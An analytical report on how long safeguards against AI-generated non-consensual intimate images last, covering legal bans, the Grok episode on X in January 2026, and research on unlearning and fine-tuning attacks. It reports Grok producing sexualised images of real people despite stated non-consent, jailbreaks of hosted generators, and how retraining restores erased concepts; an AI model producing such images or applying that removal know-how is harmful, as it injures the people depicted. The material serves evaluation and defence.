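We can infer little from the history of broken copy protection about how long data filtering will last. The work needed to restore the ability depends on how much the model learned from other pictures, and only experiments can show that. Unlearning falls between copy protection and data filtering, because the model once had the ability and may keep traces of it. The comparison becomes useful again as soon as one person trains the ability back into a model and uploads it, because nobody else has to repeat the work.

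### No legal alternative to offer

Piracy fell partly because paying became easier. In the textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM*, Ross Anderson considers the fight over DRM essentially settled by 2010, when power in the music and film industries had passed to companies such as Apple, Spotify, Amazon and Netflix. Nobody can offer a lawful version of NCII, because the lack of consent defines it. Lawful adult imagery is already plentiful, but it doesn't show the person the abuser has in mind.

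This weakens some of the evidence from piracy. Kamachee and colleagues answer the claim that safeguards are pointless once one unprotected model is public by citing a finding that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies. But those buyers had a legal alternative. For NCII, the relevant measure is how many people stop, and few of the piracy studies measured this directly. The British blocking study did find that total visits to piracy sites fell after the larger waves of blocking, so it is a better guide than the sales figures.

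The lack of a legal alternative might not matter much to people with only a slight interest. Someone who opens a nudification app as a joke can do something else when the app blocks the request. The lack of an alternative matters more to someone fixated on a particular person, because no other product will satisfy them.

Safeguards can also push away lawful users, as DRM did. An artist or an adult performer who wants nude images of consenting people has good reason to prefer a model without filters. Such users help maintain the tools and communities around unfiltered models, which abusers can also use.

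### Laws against the tools

Section 1201 of the US copyright code, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that this law covers removing a safeguard from an AI model. A person who has downloaded the weights already has access to them, and the images a model generates don't currently receive copyright protection. The Copyright Office reached a similar view in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201.

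US computer-fraud law probably doesn't help developers either. Henderson and Lemley consider a case where a developer releases an image model with a filter and users remove the filter to make NCII. They conclude that the developer would have no claim, because the users misused something they lawfully possessed and didn't break into anything.

Newer laws avoid this problem by defining banned tools by their purpose. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. A tool is covered if a reasonable person would consider that it was for that use. Anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent has a defence. An internet service that unknowingly stores such a generator for a user is not liable if it removes the generator promptly on learning what it is. In the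 *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), two ministers explain that the ban targets the people and companies who design and supply the tools, and covers AI models and bots as well as apps and websites.

The European Union's ban also covers use. Its wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), forbids selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

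These laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work. The British offence came into force on 29 June 2026, and police guidance in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) followed in October. The EU ban has applied only since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day later. Copyright law worked better against established companies than against anonymous programmers, and the same may well be true of the new laws.

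Developers also have less incentive than film studios to make their protections work. A studio that buys weak copy protection loses its own sales, so US law can mostly leave the choice of protection to the industry. Under Section 1201, device makers need not design their products to respond to any particular protection measure, with an exception for analogue video recorders. When an image model's safeguards fail, the person in the picture suffers most of the harm. Some lawmakers have tried to make developers bear some of the consequences. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of a generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards in place.

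### A worked example

An altered model is harder to use than a pirated film, so the number of people who use it depends heavily on the operators who sell access. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research company Graphika, which counted more than 24 million unique visitors to the sites of 34 synthetic NCII providers in September 2023. Many visitors may have left without making anything, but the figure shows that a few skilled people's work can reach a large audience.

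This example uses invented numbers to show how friction and services interact. Suppose that 1,000 people would make abusive images if it were easy: 850 casual users who would each make two, 130 persistent users who would each make ten, and 20 skilled users who would each make fifty. Developers then add a moderate barrier that 10% of casual users, 60% of persistent users and all skilled users get past. Later, someone opens a free service that removes the barrier for everyone.

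| Invented figures | People | People who get past the barrier | Images with no barrier | Images with the barrier | Images once the service opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 850 | 85 | 1,700 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Persistent | 130 | 78 | 1,300 | 780 | 1,300 |
| Skilled | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 183 | 4,000 | 1,950 | 4,000 |

The barrier stops 82% of the people but only 51% of the images, because the people it doesn't stop make more images each. Real creators can be even more prolific than the skilled users in the table. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, one creator posted over 1,800 videos, more than the combined output of the table's 850 casual users.

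Counting victims gives a result in between. If each casual user targets one person, each persistent user three and each skilled user ten, and no two users target the same person, the barrier cuts the number of victims by 64%, from 1,440 to 519.

If these 1,000 people wanted a film, the barrier would do little more than delay them, because any one of the 20 skilled users could post a copy for the other 999.

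Much depends on how easily casual users give up. If half of them got past the barrier instead of a tenth, the number of images would fall by only 34%. The service matters even more, because it restores all 4,000 images without anyone but the operator having to learn a new skill. But an operator has to be easy to find and usually wants payment. If half the casual users never found the service or refused to pay, the total would be 3,150, which is 850 fewer images without a change to any model. However, a service that advertises may attract people who would not otherwise have thought of making such images, and the total could then rise above 4,000.

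### Four expectations to test

The comparison suggests four expectations, each of which measurements could contradict.

1. **Detachable filters on downloaded models fail at once.** Biddle and colleagues called copy-protection checks in a personal computer's software "largely meaningless", since the owner could replace that software. A filter that comes with an open-weight model is in the same position. This expectation would be wrong if unfiltered versions took months to appear, or if most people who wanted to misuse a model left its filter running.

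2. **Hosted safeguards leak, but the company can repair them.** Some jailbreaks will always work, because users can try endless wordings. But if known jailbreaks kept working for months despite serious attempts to fix them, hosting would offer less protection than the comparison suggests. A company that doesn't try to fix them tells us about its priorities and little about the technology.

3. **Watermarks do not stop a determined remover.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes them as unable to prevent misuse but able to make users less anonymous. Biddle and colleagues thought that hidden marks identifying a film's buyer might deter some copying, because a buyer who couldn't test for the mark would never be sure of having removed it. By the same reasoning, a detector that anyone can use makes removal easier to check. A mark that survived sustained attempts by skilled people would count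 against this expectation.

4. **Friction still lowers volume.** Casual users should make fewer images when the easiest tools refuse, even though other tools exist. Testing this requires a count across all the tools people use, since a fall on one service may only mean that its users moved to another. If use of unprotected tools rose by as much as use of the protected one fell, the expectation would be wrong. That outcome is most likely when a single company adds a barrier and its competitors don't, much as The Pirate Bay's users had other piracy sites to turn to in 2012.

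## Do refusals and filters hold when the company runs the generator itself?

Refusals and filters on hosted models let some abusive requests through, but a company can often close a gap within days if it wants to. The clearest evidence comes from the chatbot Grok. Its account on the social network X published millions of sexualised images in early January 2026, and far fewer after Grok's owner restricted it. The owner left Grok's separate app and website more permissive, so the episode is evidence about what operators choose to block as well as how well their filters work.

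### What a host can do that a publisher of weights can't

Every request to a hosted model reaches the company's servers, so the company can record who asked for what. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such records. In July 2026 xAI, which developed Grok, sued a user in South Carolina whom it accused of making CSAM and NCII. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI claimed in its court filing to have helped bring about at least 244 arrests. Those arrests were for CSAM, which US law requires online services to report when they find it. The services have no such duty for images of adults, so logging has probably helped adult victims less.

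A host can also suspend accounts, though a suspended user may be able to open another. Requiring payment makes that harder and gives investigators a name to look for. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert quoted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), doubts this achieves much, because people can give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also points out that the image already exists by the time an offender is identified.

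The ability to repair safeguards matters most for their durability. A company that hosts its own generator can fix a filter for everyone at once. Unlike the administrators of high-definition discs, it has no old copies in circulation to worry about, apart from the images people have already made. It can also change, for example, who may use a feature, what standing instructions the model receives and whether finished images appear in public.

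Researchers and journalists have documented many jailbreaks of the filters on hosted image generators, including the Grok and ChatGPT jailbreaks described in Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). A hosted safeguard's durability therefore depends largely on how long each jailbreak keeps working after the company learns of it.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is an early example of a hosted generator whose safeguards mostly held. It let some sexual images through but had no known large-scale use against particular people. OpenAI at first banned users from uploading photographs of real faces for editing, and lifted the ban in September 2022 after improving its filters. Hosting was only part of the reason for the limited abuse, because the filtered training data also helped and the pictures were less realistic than today's. People may also have made abusive images privately without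 anyone outside the company finding out.

### Grok on X in January 2026

xAI also owned X, and Grok had a public account there. Anyone on X could ask the account to alter a photo, and it posted the result for others to see. Most generators return a picture privately to the person who asked, who then has to find somewhere to share it. With Grok, a request that got past the safeguards became a public post straight away.

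xAI opened image editing to all users in December 2025. Late that month, people began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a company that collects posts on X to count what the account produced. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December and over 4.4 million in the next nine.

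That is a fourteenfold increase, but it covers images of every kind, including harmless ones. It also came after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and interest in the editing feature rose sharply. The increase shows how many people will try an easy tool once they hear of it, but isn't by itself evidence that any safeguard had stopped working.

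Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and estimated that it generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Nolan reports that five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour over the same period.

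Although the dedicated websites were already not hard to find, Grok's public output was about 85 times as large as theirs. Much of Grok's output probably came from people who would never have looked for a nudification site, which fits the view that small obstacles deter casual users. But the comparison leaves out commercial nudification apps that deliver images privately, so it doesn't show that Grok produced most of the world's NCII that week.

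Conger and colleagues found that the people in the pictures included influencers, musicians and actresses as well as ordinary X users. Many victims said that X had not answered their reports and that the images stayed online.

### Why the counts differ

Four groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual, and their answers range from 41% to 85%. Each group counted something different.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images on X |
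|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | About half |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

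Conger and colleagues had the largest sample, 525,000 images. They used one AI model to find pictures containing women and a second to classify those pictures as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. Applying the sample's rate to all 4.4 million images gives an estimate of 1.8 million sexual images of women. The method was meant to be conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of just over three million sexual images from a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its total is higher than the newspaper's because it used this broad definition, included men and children, and covered a slightly longer period. Musk has sued the group over earlier research about X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal is pending.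 The newspaper's separate count makes it unlikely that the group invented the scale of the problem.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also examined about 20,000 images, but most of its sampling period came before the surge.

Oh's estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour made up 85% of the account's output, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, but the newspaper's figures imply an average of more than 20,000 an hour. Different definitions of "sexual" can't explain the gap, because these totals include all images. She may have chosen a quieter day, or her method may have missed some posts.

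The campaign group also estimated that more than 23,000 of the images were sexualised pictures of children, based on 101 in its sample. Sampling error alone could put that estimate off by about a fifth in either direction, and judging age from a picture adds further error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as at least 23,000 CSAM images. This overstates the evidence, because the count included pictures of children in swimwear and many countries define CSAM more narrowly.

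None of the four groups measured consent. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, and some pictures may have shown invented people. The totals are best read as estimates of the number of sexualised images, not victims, and a large but unknown share of those images were NCII.

### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The British prime minister's spokesperson complained that this turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". About a week later, X announced that its Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing for any user, including paying ones.

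AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured the result. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in its first sample to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. The total number of images had fallen too, so the number showing people in minimal attire must have fallen proportionally more than their share did.

AI Forensics collected its second sample at about the time X announced the clothing rule on 14 January, or slightly earlier. X may have introduced its new filters before announcing them. The limit to paying users may also explain part of the fall, if people who pay for X ask for different things from those who don't, and public interest may have been fading. Still, the fall was so large and fast that the safeguards very likely changed in some way, and AI Forensics reached the same view.

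A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in some other close-fitting outfits.

The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics, working with the magazine WIRED, found that these could produce far more explicit images than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that the group then analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This shows that sexual images remained easy to make on one of the company's services after they had become rare on another, but it does not measure the rate of abuse, because sexual pictures of invented adults are not NCII.

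The counts on X covered only public posts, so we can't tell from them how many people moved to the app or website. The fall in those counts may therefore overstate the fall in how many images people made. It probably doesn't overstate the fall in public humiliation as much, since a private image does not appear under the victim's own photograph.

### Asking again with a direct request

For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), the news agency Reuters tested Grok after X announced its new rules. Nine reporters in the United States and the United Kingdom submitted photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and invented scenarios in which the person shown had not consented.

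In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

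The share of prompts that worked fell from 82% in the first round to 67% in the second. Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed the model or its policy, or whether the difference was random. If nothing had changed and every prompt had the same chance of working, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The results are therefore strong evidence that the problem continued, though the drop is weak evidence that it became less frequent.

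OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every one of the same or nearly identical prompts. These results show that a hosted system can refuse an ordinary request when the user says that the person in the photo hasn't consented. A casual user is likely to make a similar request, though usually without mentioning consent. The results don't show how any of these systems would handle a skilled user or a more extreme request, because the reporters made plain requests and did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

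In June, WIRED reported that dozens of the hundreds of public links it reviewed to material on Grok's website led to sexualised images and videos, according to a passage quoted by Social Media Today. Some showed women who had not consented. The targets included celebrities and at least one member of the US Congress. Some of the material looked photorealistic, and the rest was stylised.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Those links were not a random sample, so they can't show whether abuse on the website was rising or falling. But the images were on xAI's own servers, so the company could have searched for them before a journalist did.

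### What regulators have found and what plaintiffs allege

The largest investigations are still open. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began one into X on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional decision. It had also found a weakness in X's age checks for pornography, which X then fixed, but said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

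Ofcom also found that it could not investigate whether Grok's standalone service created illegal images. *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Even for pornographic images, the applicable rule concerns age checks. Ofcom could therefore examine the service where the restrictions had worked best, but had much less power over the services that stayed permissive. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate inquiry into X and xAI, covering how the companies developed Grok and whether they had appropriate safeguards.

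The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Vergnolle describes it as still pending in early December. She found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports under EU law, although she considers Grok either part of X or connected closely enough to belong in them.

Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings in June that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in proper safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The commissioner had also not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

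In January, 35 US state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images, and California's attorney general ordered it to stop generating them. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, by which time xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX. Both states sued under consumer protection law, so they can argue that the companies misled the public about Grok's safety and don't have to prove who made each image.

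No court has yet tested these allegations. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a product that was behind its rivals. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports Virginia's further claims that the published standing instructions for Grok were to "assume good intent", with few limits on sexual content, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks. Virginia also calls X's January statements about the restrictions false or misleading, saying the app and website could still produce the same kind of image. It seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. Both complaints rely heavily on press investigations, so they add less independent evidence than their length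 might suggest.

The company denies tolerating the abuse. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it said the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it "acted promptly" to tighten those safeguards. It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. In the July case, it called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

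Private lawsuits are also pending, including one by three teenagers in Tennessee who say that abusers used school photographs of one of them (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). According to InternetUA, SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok. The reserve suggests that the company now expects weak safeguards to cost it money, though it is not an admission of fault.

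### Were the safeguards weak, or did the operator not apply them?

If Grok's safeguards were simply weak, other hosts might face the same trouble once enough people tried. The episode is mostly a warning about incentives if the company could have applied better safeguards but chose not to.

The Reuters tests support the second reading. The reporters didn't disguise their requests and told Grok that the people shown had not consented, so circumvention can't explain why it complied. Three rival systems refused the same requests, so the technology to refuse them existed. The company also sharply reduced sexualised images on X within about two weeks of the surge, which would have been hard if its engineers had lacked the ability to fix the problem.

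The difference between X and the app supports the same conclusion, because one company ran both and applied stricter rules where the public could see the images. It had also advertised a mode for producing adult content since the summer of 2025. Allowing sexual images of invented adults is lawful in many places, and a company can do so while still prohibiting them of real people. But this makes filtering harder, because the filter has to determine whether the person is real as well as recognise nudity.

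Some evidence better fits the first reading, that the system failed to detect abuse rather than being designed to permit it. Sexualised images of real women were still appearing on Grok's website in June, five months after the scandal and with lawsuits under way. By then the company had strong reasons to prevent them, and it removed the examples after WIRED asked about them.

The readings also overlap, because a company can decide how much to spend on safeguards. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly build strong filters or check them often. On this evidence, the January surge resulted mainly from the operator's choices. The later failures are harder to judge, but regulators and courts can demand the company's internal records, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

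This partly supports the expectation that hosted safeguards let some images through but companies can repair them. The fall on X shows that a host can make a large change quickly. It isn't clear how hard the company tried to repair Grok's safeguards, so the later failures don't show that repair is impossible. There is less evidence about hosts that do try. Outsiders seldom learn when a company first heard of a jailbreak, so they can't easily measure how long it took to fix.

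### Refusing lawful requests

Stricter safeguards also block harmless uses. When X limited image creation to paying users, most of its users lost the feature, including those who wanted to restore old family photos or edit pictures of their pets. The later rule against revealing clothing applied to all real people, including users who wanted swimsuit pictures of themselves.

Little public data exists on how often hosted generators refuse lawful requests. Outsiders have trouble measuring this, partly because systems don't always give a reason. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across the two Reuters rounds, but it replied that the request was inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it returned a generic error, gave no answer or made pictures of somebody else. A user whose lawful request returns an error can't tell whether a filter blocked it or the service failed.

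Wrongful blocking probably affects some groups more than others. In 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested commercial image classifiers for the Guardian and found that they tended to rate photos of women, including medical ones, as more sexual than comparable photos of men. A generator that relies on such a classifier would wrongly block more pictures of women, the group the filter is mainly meant to protect.

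Even an accurate filter's refusals are mostly mistakes when abuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It stops 950 abusive requests and 9,990 lawful ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. A company that sees mostly complaints from lawful users may be tempted to loosen the filter, even though it lets through 99% of lawful requests.

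Abuse was common on Grok's account in January. If 41% of a million requests had been for abusive images, the same filter would have stopped 389,500 of them and wrongly refused 5,900 other requests, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would have been mistakes. The real share would have been somewhat higher, because some of the sexualised pictures showed people who had consented or who did not exist. Concern for lawful users was still a weak reason to leave the account unrestricted during the surge.

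## Which safeguards survive once anyone can download the model?

No known safeguard in a downloadable model will stop someone who is willing to keep retraining the model. Some safeguards slow that person down, and some prevent people from accidentally removing them. Researchers have begun to measure both effects, mostly in small tests on older models, and a safeguard's inventors usually run its tests.

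### A filter that needs its user's cooperation

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 after a beta test, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that none of these was a substantial barrier to misuse. As with any downloaded model, users could ignore the terms and turn off the filter. The company also didn't report using the beta test to check whether the model could produce nonconsensual intimate imagery.

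Even a filter that never made a mistake would work only for as long as the user left it on. For this reason, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) leave filters out of the 16 research problems they list in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, although they still think supplying them can be very valuable. A business that doesn't want sexual images on its website can use one, and some casual users never change the default settings.

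To last any longer than that, a safeguard has to be in the weights, through either data filtering or unlearning.

### What unlearning changes

One common unlearning method, as Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) describe it in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, starts with two copies of the finished model. The developer freezes one copy and trains the other to move away from it on a single concept. For each noisy picture, the trained copy should learn to predict

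$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(c) - \epsilon_0(\varnothing)]$$

Here $\epsilon_0(c)$ is the noise the frozen copy predicts when the request names the unwanted concept, $\epsilon_0(\varnothing)$ is its prediction for an empty request, and $\eta$ sets the effect's strength. The bracketed term is the change in the prediction from naming the concept. Subtracting it reverses that change, so a request for a nude person moves the picture away from nudity.

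The developer wants to remove an ability from the model, but this training only corrects the model's predictions for particular requests. The model can learn those corrections and still keep much of what it had learned before. Aladawi and colleagues discuss a version of the method that changes only the layers linking the words of a request to the picture. The weights that hold the visual knowledge stay the same, so later training only has to restore the link.

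*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines the same problem in networks that learn logical formulas, a far simpler task than drawing. Traces of an erased clause remained in the weights, and training on unrelated clauses could bring it back. This training moved the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction from the erasure, mostly undoing it. The reversal may be less exact in image models, but tests on them have found the same kind of recovery.

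### Losing the safeguard by accident

Many people fine-tune image models for harmless reasons, such as adding a drawing style or a picture of their dog. This can make a model regain a concept it had unlearned, even when none of the new training pictures show it. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) called this "concept resurgence". *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) also found that suppressed content could return after training on harmless pictures, and warned that many users don't know this.

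Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, measured the effect on versions of Stable Diffusion that had unlearned guns. They fine-tuned each version on four pictures of a dog, then tested how often it produced a gun. These are the results for four unlearning methods, including their own, SHACE:

| Unlearning method | Standard test, before → after | Adversarial test, before → after |
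|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 20% → 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 10% → 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 36% → 56% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |

On a third test, some of the older methods did better after the dog training than before, so the size of the effect depends on the test.

Some attention heads, the components that relate the words of a request to parts of the picture, barely change during ordinary fine-tuning, and after an erasure they tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. SHACE therefore leaves those heads alone and makes the erasure in the rest of the network. When Li and colleagues erased guns without this precaution, the model scored 0% on the standard test before the dog training and 34% after it, so testing only before release would have missed the failure.

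SHACE, Li and colleagues' method for erasing concepts from a model, kept working through 600 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. They also report good results for nudity. But the fine-tuning used unrelated pictures, and they accept that no method of this kind, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately trains the erased concept back in.

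Erased concepts often return when a model is trained further, but not always. Aladawi and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on two concepts, golf balls and the style of Van Gogh. One of the eight erasures failed from the start. Of the other seven, three wore off during further training and four held. The researchers then added a hardening step, which takes about six minutes. It narrowly stopped Van Gogh's style from returning. A classifier recognised the style in up to 28.6% of images, and the researchers counted 30% or more as a return. Of the two golf-ball erasures that had worn off, hardening delayed the return in one from the first stage of the test to the fourth and made no difference in the other.

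One possible explanation for why objects are easier to regain than styles is that the network stores an object compactly, whereas a style depends on many parts of the network working together. The tests don't show whether nudity is more like an object or a style.

Casual users rarely fine-tune models, so they seldom damage safeguards this way themselves. They may still come across models with damaged safeguards, because hobbyists share the models they fine-tune and may not realise that a safeguard has gone.

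### Retraining on purpose

Someone who wants a model to produce sexual images will train it on sexual images, which is a much harder test for a safeguard. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result that Kamachee and colleagues cite, with a method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of such training.

GIFT alternates between training the model normally on safe pictures, to preserve its quality, and training it to make larger errors on unwanted ones. It also pushes the network's internal activity on the unwanted pictures towards random noise, so that less information remains for later training to recover.

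The researchers then trained the protected model on sexual images and examined its output after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The model produced noise or failed pictures, but it could still learn harmless subjects. A model protected by ESD quickly regained the ability to make explicit images. An earlier method, IMMA, also blocked the retraining, but it damaged the model's ability to learn anything else.

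These were small tests. Abdalla and colleagues used one older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and protected it against one concept at a time. They split 40 sexual images between building the defence and attacking it. GIFT completely blocked retraining on an art style only until about step 600. After that, the model began to copy its training pictures, though it still couldn't apply the style to new subjects. The researchers say GIFT doesn't guarantee full immunity.

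The number of training steps is also a poor measure of effort. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training pictures could be the larger obstacle, though they consider its size unclear. It is probably small for nudity, since pictures of nude strangers are plentiful online. A safeguard that lasts 2,500 steps might therefore deter a beginner but delay a skilled user by less than a day.

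Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, tried to protect particular photographs instead of removing an ability from the model. Existing tools let people protect a picture before posting it by adding faint changes that interfere with later AI editing. Kang and colleagues trained an image model to respond more strongly to those changes, so that edits to a protected picture come out badly. They then tried to train this response away.

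One study scored protection by how different the edits of a protected picture looked from the edits of an unprotected one. The original model scored 0.225, and a basic modified version scored 0.751 but lost its protection after one round of retraining. A version trained against longer simulated attacks still scored 0.622 after 20 rounds, and 0.495 in a repeat of the experiment. This version also reproduced ordinary pictures less faithfully, which would affect everyone who used the model.

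Kang and colleagues assumed in their experiment that an attacker couldn't obtain an unprotected version of the model, but in practice someone who wants to edit a photograph can use a different model. They describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". They add that a person who trusts an exaggerated guarantee is worse off than one who knows the protection is fragile, which matters to anyone deciding whether to post a photograph.

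### Why stronger erasure damages other pictures

Making unlearning more thorough may also remove things the model ought to keep. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen methods and found none that both erased a concept strongly and preserved the concepts closest to it. The most thorough method almost eliminated horses, even when a request only hinted at one by mentioning a jockey, but it also spoiled pictures of donkeys. Across five target concepts, it scored 18 out of 100 for preserving related ones. A gentler method scored 85, but the erased concept still appeared in about a quarter of the images made from indirect requests.

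Wang and colleagues explain this by the overlap between concepts inside the network. They prove, under assumptions that they partly check by experiment, that

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average disturbance to other concepts, $\kappa$ the share of the target's internal territory that other concepts also occupy, $\varepsilon$ the highest remaining chance that a request produces the target, and $L$ a measure of how sharply the pictures respond to internal changes. If nothing overlaps, $\kappa$ is zero and a perfect erasure need not harm anything. The estimated overlap was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs, so for equally thorough erasure and the same $L$, the least possible damage is about three times as large for dogs. The most thorough method did preserve far more of the concepts related to castles than of those related to dogs.

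The study covered objects, not nudity. But images of nude bodies presumably overlap a lot with images of swimwear, medical illustrations and ordinary anatomy, so thoroughly erasing nudity from a model will probably make it worse at generating some of these.

### How small changes overturned claims of durability

Researchers had already found problems with such claims about language models. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR. In the published tests of RepNoise, a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR had reportedly resisted as many as 5,000 training steps and was tested against 28 variations of attack.

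Qi and colleagues reran the RepNoise test five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. At two of the training speeds they tried, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR also failed in some repeated runs. Different training software, slightly different settings or a different format for the test questions could change the results just as much.

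The published RepNoise figures were genuine, and Qi and colleagues could reproduce them by removing the randomness. But an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so a typical run is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. It is a better guide to whether ordinary users might remove a safeguard by accident.

One recommendation is to limit each claim about a safeguard to a stated threat, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for an image model would give the number of training steps, the kind and number of training pictures, the range of settings and the worst result across many runs.

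None of the image-model results above meets that standard yet. The 2,500-step figure deserves particular caution because GIFT's idea of pushing internal activity towards noise comes from RepNoise. GIFT has other components and may do better, but independent researchers need to try to break it. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim resistance to thousands of steps or more, while the best defences tested by others have lasted only several hundred. Most of that evidence comes from language models, but the gap between Kang and colleagues' two runs suggests that image models can be just as sensitive to chance.

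### What developers report testing

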